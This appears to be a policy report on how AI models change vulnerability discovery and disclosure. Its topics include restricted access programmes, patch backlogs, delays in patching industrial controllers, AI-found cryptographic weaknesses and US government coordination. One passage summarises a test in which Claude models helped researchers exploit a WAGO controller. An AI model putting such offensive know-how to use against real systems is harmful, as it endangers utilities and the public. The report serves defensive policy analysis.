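Flaws get fixed much faster when whoever finds them owns the code and has staff to repair it. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These counts may include many trivial problems, but they suggest that fixes are held up by a shortage of people with the authority and time to make changes. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than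 ten developers had written more than 90 percent of the code added in a year.

A flood of reports could therefore make matters worse, since a good finding may wait behind several false alarms.

Patch the Planet, the open-source programme that later found the PHP flaws' full impact, tries to do the sorting for maintainers. OpenAI set it up with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers ask each project what help it wants. They reproduce every finding, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide whether to accept each patch. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, by November the programme had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

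That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, compared with one known patch for every eight flaws Anthropic reported. The comparison does not reliably favour either programme, because OpenAI counts issues before validation, one patch can fix several issues, and projects that join Patch the Planet have agreed to spend time on the work. Still, it fits the earlier finding that maintainers fix reviewed reports more often than unreviewed ones. Patch the Planet is hard to scale, because Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the initial effort, which covered 19 projects.

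In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that some maintainers had asked for everything the model found, including findings that nobody had reviewed. Projects that opt in get reports with a proof of concept, an explanation and possible patches. These reports arrive sooner than reviewed ones would, but they may be wrong.

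If the scanner were only as accurate as Mythos Preview was in May, a project that received 50 reports marked serious could expect about 31 serious flaws, 14 lesser ones and five false alarms. A well-staffed project might accept that in exchange for speed, while a project run by two volunteers might decline the service. An opt-in service spares maintainers reports they don't want, but it leaves the flaws in the projects that decline, which may have the fewest people to find them.

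### Kingmakers and resellers

Staged access gives AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that talent, data and infrastructure used to provide most of the competitive advantage, and that access to models now matters too. A security vendor left out of an early release may lose customers to a competitor that was included, even if the excluded vendor has better engineers.

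Anthropic's first choices are easy to defend. Any sensible list of keystone defenders would include Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. It would also include Amazon and Google, although both have invested in Anthropic, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The June expansion is harder to judge because Anthropic declined to name the 150 new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. Some participants may have asked for secrecy to avoid attracting spies. But an excluded company would struggle to object that Anthropic admitted a comparable competitor if it doesn't know who got in.

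Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and naming participants after a delay would make favouritism easier to detect. Identity-based programmes need these safeguards too, since somebody still decides which kinds of work qualify. Governments can also override a company's choices. The US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5 for a time, so even a well-chosen partner can lose the model.

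Security vendors may also resell the advantage of early access. Before June, approved organisations mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began to let selected vendors build one of these models into what they sell. Anthropic announced similar plans in August. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to Glasswing, to OpenAI's partner programme and to Anthropic's October programme for infrastructure, so the same firms can gain from each new release.

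Resale is also one of the few ways for a hospital to benefit from a model it could never run itself, and it is safer than giving the hospital direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of such products would receive only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, and could not ask the model for an exploit. The complaint is therefore strongest against exclusive deals. If any vendor that met published security conditions could join, competition would limit the price vendors could charge for the advantage, though a small utility still could not easily pay it.

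### A utility with nobody to run the model

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output, about a third of what Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups that include local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. If all of it went to the 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get $20,000 of access.

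But those credits would not cover the wages of someone who knows what to do with the model. Even with a model, the water utility in the example could not repair its remote-access appliance. It might use the model for worthwhile jobs such as listing its software, checking its firewall settings or going through security alerts. Someone would still have to give the model the right information and recognise a bad answer before it led to a changed setting near the pumps.

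Anthropic (2026) launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October. It supplies models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to those who protect operational technology. Johnson lists eleven firms that Anthropic is working with. Four are consultancies (PwC, Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture) and two are general security vendors (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other five have expertise in industrial equipment, such as pumps and valves, that an AI company lacks. Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber secure industrial systems, and Rockwell Automation and Hitachi make the equipment.

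This comes much closer than a login to meeting the needs of an operator with few staff. Anthropic says it will start small, with a few providers, to learn what works, and it accepts that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Such providers may reach large operators long before they reach a rural water system, because large operators are more likely to be their customers already.

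State governments could extend the benefits of early access to more operators. Anthropic has offered more than half of the US states models and technical support to help them scan and patch code, respond to incidents and run test attacks. A state team that learned to use the models could serve hundreds of small utilities and hire specialists that none of them could afford. The team would also need permission to inspect the utilities' networks, and someone would have to pay for the repairs it recommended.

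### How long the head start lasts, and whether it has worked

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI was already close. It reported in June that GPT-5.5 scored 26 percent and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. Mythos Preview had scored 17 percent in Anthropic's two-hour runs. The set-ups differed, so the scores can't be used to rank the models, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic has a long lead. Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities, which preserved some of the head start for defenders.

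Open models are the bigger threat. If they trail the best closed ones by about four months, as The Decoder's earlier comparison suggests, attackers could have had something like Mythos Preview by late summer. On 2 November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began, seven out of eight flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch. The head start probably gave Microsoft or Apple enough time to fix much of their own code, but most volunteer projects and the operators who depend on them probably needed longer.

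Defenders can renew a short lead with each new model, since they are the first to see the flaws that its predecessor missed. This works only if they clear the old findings before the next batch arrives. At the rates of the past summer, the open-source backlog would grow by about 18 flaws a day even if nobody released a better model.

One event suggests that a small lead can matter. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a successful Firefox exploit at the contest. If the entrants withdrew because they had all relied on that flaw, one fix stopped most of the skilled people who had prepared to attack the browser. Contestants, like criminals, choose flaws that are useful in an attack,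 so this is better evidence about attackers than duplicate reports from researchers. But it involves only one flaw, in a program that updates itself within days.

Mosk's comparison of Glasswing's technology partners with Chinese firms is the nearest thing to an independent measurement of the programme's effect. It supports the head start less than the 70 percent fall in the chance of early exploitation may suggest. When a company publishes more than twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before, the share they use falls without anyone becoming safer. The early fixes may still have prevented later attacks, which the comparison would not yet have captured.

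Anthropic itself judged in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Google has counted more zero-days per month in 2026 than in 2025, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the programme.

A better test would take flaws that existed in April 2026 and compare how often attackers later exploited those in code that partners had scanned with those in similar code that nobody had scanned. Outsiders would need to know which programs the partners examined and when, and which flaws they fixed. The public record was limited when VulnCheck checked it in June. Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories for open-source flaws, but its public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws.

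## Flaws that infrastructure operators cannot patch quickly

A day's warning, or a few months' use of a better model, helps organisations that can change their software in that time. Operators of pumps, turbines and circuit breakers often can't, and may have to leave a flaw open for months after a patch exists. A flaw in the mathematics behind encryption can take everyone years to remove.

### Why the patch waits

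The computer that runs a pump or a valve is usually a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged machine that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. Updating it normally requires a restart, during which it can't control the equipment. Operators therefore tend to save updates for a planned shutdown, which may come once or twice a year, or less often in a plant that runs continuously.

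Some controllers exist to prevent accidents, for instance by closing a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers test and certify these controllers in a particular configuration, and changing the software can mean repeating part of that work. Contracts can add to the delay. Many operators buy a controller as part of a complete system, and the firm that built the system may refuse to support it if they install an update the firm hasn't approved. Industrial equipment also commonly stays in use for 15 or 20 years, which can be longer than its maker supports it, and the only real way to fix a flaw in an unsupported device is to replace the device.

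Operators also have reason to fear the patch itself. If a water plant's controller doesn't restart after an update, the plant may have to stop supplying water, and a spare may take weeks to arrive. The plant may not be able to recover by restoring the old version, as a shop can when an update breaks its website.

A run of outages in November 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive security patching can be, although officials linked only one of the outages to it. That outage hit the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications and breaks foreign codes. The table is based on the Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

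| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for more than four hours | A fault in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
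| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance (the NSA), patching (the director of national intelligence) |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up". The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance. Both statements can be true, since staff install patches during maintenance.

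If Clayton is right, the patch took down a classified network at an agency with plenty of experts, 27 days after PHP's maintainers released it. That is slow for a web host, so the example is better evidence of the risk of patching in general than of the risk of patching hastily. Microsoft's defect came from a fix that the company had begun to install over the summer, which suggests that a faulty change can go unnoticed for months. But Microsoft has not said what the fix was for, so it may have been unrelated to security.

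### A controller that has to wait 150 days

Suppose a controller at a water treatment plant regulates the chlorine dose. Its maker is about to publish a flaw together with a patch, but the utility can't install the patch until the plant's next planned shutdown, 150 days later. A week's notice before publication would give the utility time to make the controller harder to reach or prepare to manage without it, though the patch would still have to wait for the shutdown.

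| Measure | What the utility has to know | Main drawback | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the controller from outside networks | Which models have the flaw | Engineers have to drive to the site | Months, with enough staff |
| Filter the traffic that reaches it | Which connection an attacker would use | The filter may block something the plant needs | Until the shutdown |
| Monitor it | What an attack looks like | Someone has to watch, and be able to respond | Until the shutdown |
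| Run the process by hand | How serious the threat is | Every shift needs more people, who also make mistakes | Hours or days |

None of these requires the patch or an explanation of how the flaw works. But the utility needs to know which model of controller it owns and what else depends on the connection it is about to close, and finding out could easily take the whole week.

In a rough calculation, filtering and disconnection remove most of the risk to a controller, and a week's advance notice removes a little more. Suppose an unprotected controller has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised on each day after a flaw is published. Over 150 days, that adds up to about 14 percent. If filtering and disconnection are in place from the day of publication and cut the daily chance to 0.01 percent, the total is 1.5 percent. If the utility hears of the flaw only on that day and needs a week to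 arrange them, the total is about 2.1 percent. Advance notice matters more if attackers rush in during the first few days, as they did with PHP.

The utility could also stop the plant early and patch at once. Suppose an unplanned update has a 3 percent chance of stopping the water supply, and that this would do as much harm as an attack. The utility should then wait if the measures work, because the chance of an attack while it waits is only 1.5 percent, and patch immediately if they don't, because that chance rises to 14 percent. In practice, a failed update with engineers standing by is probably less harmful than an attack, which favours patching somewhat sooner. The utility needs to know whether a filter closes the route to the flaw, and the maker is the best party to test that before publication.

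If plants shut down once a year on different dates, keeping the flaw secret until all of them have done so would require a year-long embargo. With 10 recipients and the assumptions of the earlier model, a secret has about an 8 percent chance of lasting that long at the higher rate of rediscovery and about 45 percent at the lower one. The lower rate may be more realistic for controllers, which few people study. But the plants could use the year only if somebody told them about the flaw, and a thousand utilities would leak the secret about once every five days.

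### A test on one industrial controller

Operators could once reasonably leave a controller unpatched because it was hard to attack. In September 2026, the security company Forescout reported a test of how much AI reduces that difficulty. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude to attack a single WAGO 750-831 controller in a test environment, through a flaw that had been public since 2021.

The researchers had the advantage of starting with the device itself, a copy of its software, and a working exploit they had written in earlier research for a similar WAGO controller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got as far as crashing the device. With the larger Claude Opus 4.6, they ran their own code on it without a password, though the model needed a good deal of expert help to avoid dead ends and understand how the device worked. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost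 $535.74. Claude permanently destroyed the device when they tried to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling it remotely.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI model did not build the exploit entirely by itself. The researchers also started with direct access to the controller, so they did not test whether AI could have broken into a utility's network to reach it. They did not disturb a physical process either. Press coverage connected the test with attacks on water utilities, but Forescout does not say that water utilities use this model of controller.

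On the other hand, neither Claude model was the strongest available by September. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary software, Mythos Preview had turned about ten times as many known flaws into exploits as Opus 4.6. Industrial devices are harder targets, because attackers often have no source code and can't easily see why an attempt failed, but a newer model would probably have needed less help. The destroyed controller is also little comfort to a utility, because destroying the device would achieve a saboteur's aim, even if losing control of it might frustrate a criminal who wants a ransom.

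Attackers have managed with simpler methods. A few weeks before the test became public, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted drinking-water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, and some utilities briefly suspended water service or had to deal with sewage floods. Forescout notes that attackers can disrupt a plant without a sophisticated exploit if its controllers are open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers in sectors such as water and energy. Ampyx Cyber's *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A* (2026) describes the targets as controllers exposed to the internet.

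Earlier notice of flaws would do little to protect a controller that anyone can reach online. Taking it off the internet protects it against both known and undiscovered flaws. Forescout recommends this, along with switching off unneeded services such as file transfer, watching for repeated crashes, and rehearsing the response to an attack. This work takes skilled people, whom small utilities lack. The White House's Project Watershed 250 is meant to bring private security experts to water utilities. Anthropic's infrastructure programme similarly sends engineers to the firms that protect industrial systems.

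### When the flaw is in the mathematics

A controller's owner can at least replace the controller. Some flaws lie in methods that nearly every computer uses.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a device check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find one.

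A patch can fix a programming mistake in an encryption library. But if the mathematical problem that the encryption relies on turns out to be easier than people thought, even a perfect program is weak, and operators have to switch to a method based on a different problem. A bank can't complete the switch alone, because both ends of every connection have to support the new method. Some devices can never switch because the old method is built into their chips.

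Cryptographers have designed replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for them, but moving to them is slow. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move certain uses of their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Even a pilot project has until the end of 2027.

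That schedule was designed with quantum computers in mind. Over the following months, AI gave the government another reason to hurry.

### The warnings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered that some common internet cryptography is weaker than people had believed, and both told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been holding private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

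The public heard on 2 December, in two official statements that differed in tone. The NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate joint statement, US authorities said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

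The two statements don't contradict each other. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit without large resources is not an emergency for a shop, but it is a serious problem for an agency that must keep secrets for decades. Officials also had to get people to start a long job without causing a panic. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the episode has made the ability to swap algorithms the real measure of readiness. A water utility would have struggled to tell what either statement required of it. The urgent advice was not addressed to it because it doesn't run national security systems, though it may well use the same encryption.

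Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the substance of the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On 5 December, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. In the version published by Anthropic (2026), they say that the weaknesses were always there, that NIST's new standards don't share them, and that the public is in no immediate danger. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

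They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) notes that they also did not identify the affected systems or the models that found the weaknesses.

By then, The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Its sources said that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It is unclear which companies complied. Alspach cites a Reuters source who said that Google had largely halted such research in November and that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Alspach also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had stopped some work at the NSA's request. The companies' joint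 statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. The NSA has since disputed the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The account of the request rests on anonymous sources, though several news organisations have reported it.

### What operators can do without the details

The PHP flaws were easy to find for someone who knew where to look. The cryptographic weaknesses are probably much harder to find, since the companies used unreleased models, and a reader of the December warnings can't simply ask a public chatbot for the missing details. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so others with comparable models may well do the same. If open models gain mathematical ability as fast as they have gained cyber ability, people using them could find such weaknesses years before the federal deadlines.

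Withholding the details does less harm here than it would with most flaws, because people can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. But they will find it harder to decide what to move first. A hospital with 200 connected devices can't tell which of them use the weakest method. Anthropic and OpenAI know which method that is, and presumably used that knowledge to plan their own move. They could privately tell suppliers which uses are most urgent without revealing any mathematics.

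Operators can also set priorities from how long their information has to stay secret. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for the quantum threat that works equally well for this one. There is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is how long the information has to stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the old encryption, and z is how long it will be before someone can break it. The rule includes x because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later, a danger that the June order, White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, also cites. If a hospital's records have to stay private for 30 years and the replacement takes five, an attack that becomes possible in year 20 will still expose some of them. Nothing the hospital does later can protect what somebody has already recorded.

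A command to a pump doesn't need to stay secret for long, so x is close to zero. The water utility's danger comes from y. If its controller accepts any update with the maker's digital signature, an attacker who could forge the signature could install any software. When the method of checking signatures is built into the hardware, y is the time until the utility replaces the controller, which could be 15 years. The hospital therefore loses more from each month of delay now, while the utility faces a worse attack later and should at least stop buying controllers whose signature-checking method can't be changed.

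### Careful disclosure or less research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that people who find flaws should be careful about what they publish. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate more closely, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she distinguishes such caution and coordination from slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that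 interest.

The case for restriction starts from the fear of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a mathematical idea may fit into a few pages. With ordinary software such as web servers, more research means fewer flaws, because finding a flaw usually leads to a patch within weeks. But a better attack on an old encryption method leads to no new remedy, because everyone already knows they have to switch. Until they do, each improvement mainly makes a stolen copy more useful.

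That argument is fairly strong for work that would turn a known weakness in an old method into a practical attack, but much weaker for tests of the replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-assisted findings on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the leading post-quantum methods. Both companies say these findings are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. Goldwasser judges that the proposed attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use today. If the new methods have a worse problem, it would be far better to learn of it now than in 2031, after governments and utilities have spent years installing them. Open publication also lets outside cryptographers check the work.

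Some research on the old methods is also useful because it shows how much time is left. The companies' findings gave the NSA more reason to tell people to hurry. A small, well-guarded team could provide such estimates, which makes that part of the reported request easier to defend than a general halt. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate, since a technique invented for one method may work on another. And a pause in the United States gains time only while researchers elsewhere are well behind.

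Alspach, citing Reuters, reports that the NSA is also considering security clearances for specialists in the field, limits on what commercial users can do, and a requirement that AI companies submit significant findings to it first. Whether a state should have such powers is a question that extends beyond cryptography, but the details would matter a lot for cryptographic research. If every academic test of a new standard had to wait for official approval, weaknesses that open research would have caught could remain in place.

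### Disclosure for slow repairs

When a repair takes years, nobody can keep the flaw secret until the repair is finished, so disclosure has to aim to reduce harm in the meantime. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would transform cyber risk in months rather than years. On the same day, the US president signed his order on post-quantum cryptography, which has deadlines of 2030 and 2031.

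The maker of a controller should publish a flaw when a tested workaround is ready, since most plants will not have installed the patch for a year or more. It could give the firms that build and maintain control systems a week or two's notice, with enough detail to check that the workaround doesn't stop the plant. Operators need less detail, but they need to know how long the workaround must stay in place. A utility can run a plant by hand for a weekend, but if the patch is five months away, it should spend the weekend setting up a network filter instead. If the maker will never patch an old model, it should say so on the first day, because the owner may need a year to find the money for a new one.

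Finders can reasonably withhold technical details for longer than the usual 30 or 45 days when most of the affected equipment is still unpatched. Withholding them protects less if attackers can get the patch and study it, so it works best where the maker gives updates only to customers. It also needs a review date. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their methods, and naming one now would probably be unwise. They could still name conditions for publishing, such as completion of the most urgent migrations or evidence that someone else has found the same weaknesses. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy is still protecting anyone.

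## Who decides who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves to report the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and to withhold their methods from the public. They could do so because they had the information first, and whoever learns of a flaw first still makes most decisions about early access.

Someone must decide who may use a restricted model, who hears of a flaw, and when to tell the public. In the PHP case, OpenAI chose who could use the restricted models behind the audit. PHP's maintainers, with help from OpenAI and Wiz, chose which companies heard of the flaws. The maintainers also set the release date, though leaks undercut it.

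### Four candidates for three decisions

Maintainers, AI companies, coordinators and governments all have some claim to decide.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The code, and whether the patch works | They have to repair the flaw | Fast with staff, slow without | Embarrassment, sponsors | Finders, who can publish, and users, who can switch |
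| AI companies | The model, and the flaws it has found | They built the model | Fast | Customers, rivals, their own systems | Courts, regulators and customers |
| Coordinators | Which suppliers use the code | Trust from earlier cases | Limited by the number of analysts | Funders, and sometimes customers | Funders, and finders who can go elsewhere |
| Governments | Attackers, and which services matter most | They answer for public safety | Slow, except in emergencies | Spying, favouring their own country | Voters and courts, if they know what happened |

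Maintainers have the best claim to decide who hears of a flaw, because nobody can run a disclosure for long without the people writing the patch. But they often don't know who uses their code, and a coordinator can fill that gap. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, on the "decades of trust" between the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and the people who find and fix flaws. CERT/CC is not fully independent, since its *VINCE* page, the entrance to its coordination system, names CISA as sponsor. Industry also set up its own coordinators in 2026, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Red Hat and Chainguard sell patched software, so hearing of flaws early helps their business.

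Governments know more than maintainers about active attackers and essential services, which is a good reason to let them suggest recipients. Letting them control the list is riskier, because their intelligence agencies may want to use the same flaws. AI companies have the weakest claim to choose recipients, even if they found the flaw, because they know little about who depends on the software and might favor their own customers.

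The company that develops a restricted model has a strong claim to decide who uses it, because it can test the model, monitor its users and suspend an account within minutes. But a bad choice may harm people who never dealt with the company, so a government has good grounds to set minimum conditions. Having officials pick the users would be impractical, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of them, more than any government office could examine in time. It would make more sense for the government to set the conditions, the company to apply them, and someone independent of both to hear complaints.

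The maintainer knows whether the patch works, which helps in choosing a publication date, but also has a reason to put off bad news. A finder's deadline limits that delay. Once word of a flaw starts to leak, hours matter, and a committee of government agencies would probably be too slow to set the date. Governments can help without controlling it, as CERT-EU and Britain's NCSC did by issuing warnings before the PHP release. When the finder and the maintainer disagree, a coordinator with nothing to sell is best placed to settle the dispute.

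### The executive order of June 2026

The US government also claimed a say in who gets access when the White House issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. The order covers sharing flaws and access to models, but sets no rule for when to tell the public about a flaw.

It told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for flaws, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and validate flaws, decide which to repair first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. It is also supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate or disrupt each other's work.

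The order created a category called "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and a classified test of cyber ability sets the threshold. Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They may also work with the government to choose those partners.

| Part of the order | Who has to act | Deadline | Effect outside the federal government |
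|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems | CISA | 2 July | None directly |
| Easier access to security tools for states, localities and infrastructure operators | CISA | 2 July | Operators may decline |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | 2 July | AI companies and operators may stay out |
| Classified test of models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Developers have no right to opt out |
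| Framework for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Developers may refuse |

The order requires agencies to build the system but leaves companies free to ignore most of it. The exception is the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but it can't stop the NSA from testing one that is already on sale. The order also says that its section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

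An earlier draft asked for models 90 days before public release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The cut to 30 days is smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. Banks and other infrastructure companies might have had the model for part of the 90 days, while the final text lets the government have it alone for 30 days before any other trusted partner. If attackers get a comparable model 120 days after the developer finishes its own, a full 30 days of government access uses up a quarter of the head start before any hospital supplier can start using the model. That could still be worthwhile if agencies use the time to repair their own systems or find a dangerous weakness in the model's safeguards.

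The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get easier access to security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It requires CISA to issue directives and guidance for this purpose but provides no new money. It also directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but these are for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, and few rural hospitals develop such tools. The closing provisions make everything subject to available funds and create no enforceable rights, so a utility that gets no help can't sue for it under the order.

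### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Reports arrive through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination system. Software checks them, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. CERT/CC then considers the results for coordinated disclosure. A senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government work together on the most urgent repairs. At the launch, the administrators were still building a way to send details of flaws to those who need them without leaks.

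Gold Eagle is operating, but outsiders can't tell how much it does. The White House (2026) announced that it had begun to receive and prioritise flaws but gave no numbers. The announcement mentioned "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies but named none. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source AI models were taking part but not which ones. SC Media expected Anthropic to join (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). A month after the launch, the government had still said very little about how the clearinghouse would work, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

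The PHP flaws would have been an obvious case for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. OpenAI's account lists CISA and two White House bodies, among others, as brought in by responders, but not the Treasury or Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle may have helped through CISA, but it evidently didn't lead the response.

Gold Eagle has no power to make anyone report a flaw or install a patch. CISA describes it as an addition to existing channels, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, which runs a rival project, doesn't expect people to report flaws there first, but thinks it could be useful for flaws that need national coordination. Moussouris similarly says that a clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants. She thinks it could achieve more by coordinating the government's own scans.

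Its capacity is also in doubt. Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. If Gold Eagle received a tenth as many flaws as were published in August 2026 and each took an analyst half a day, it would need about 17 analysts working every day of the month. Automation can reduce that number, but somebody still has to talk to the maintainers.

Critics also question the choice of the Treasury. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but Moussouris says the department has neither the coordinating role nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for raising awareness of flaws. His firm sells security to the same market, so he has some interest in a smaller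 government role. The complaint about CISA is still fair, because a new organisation can't quickly replace the contacts CISA has lost.

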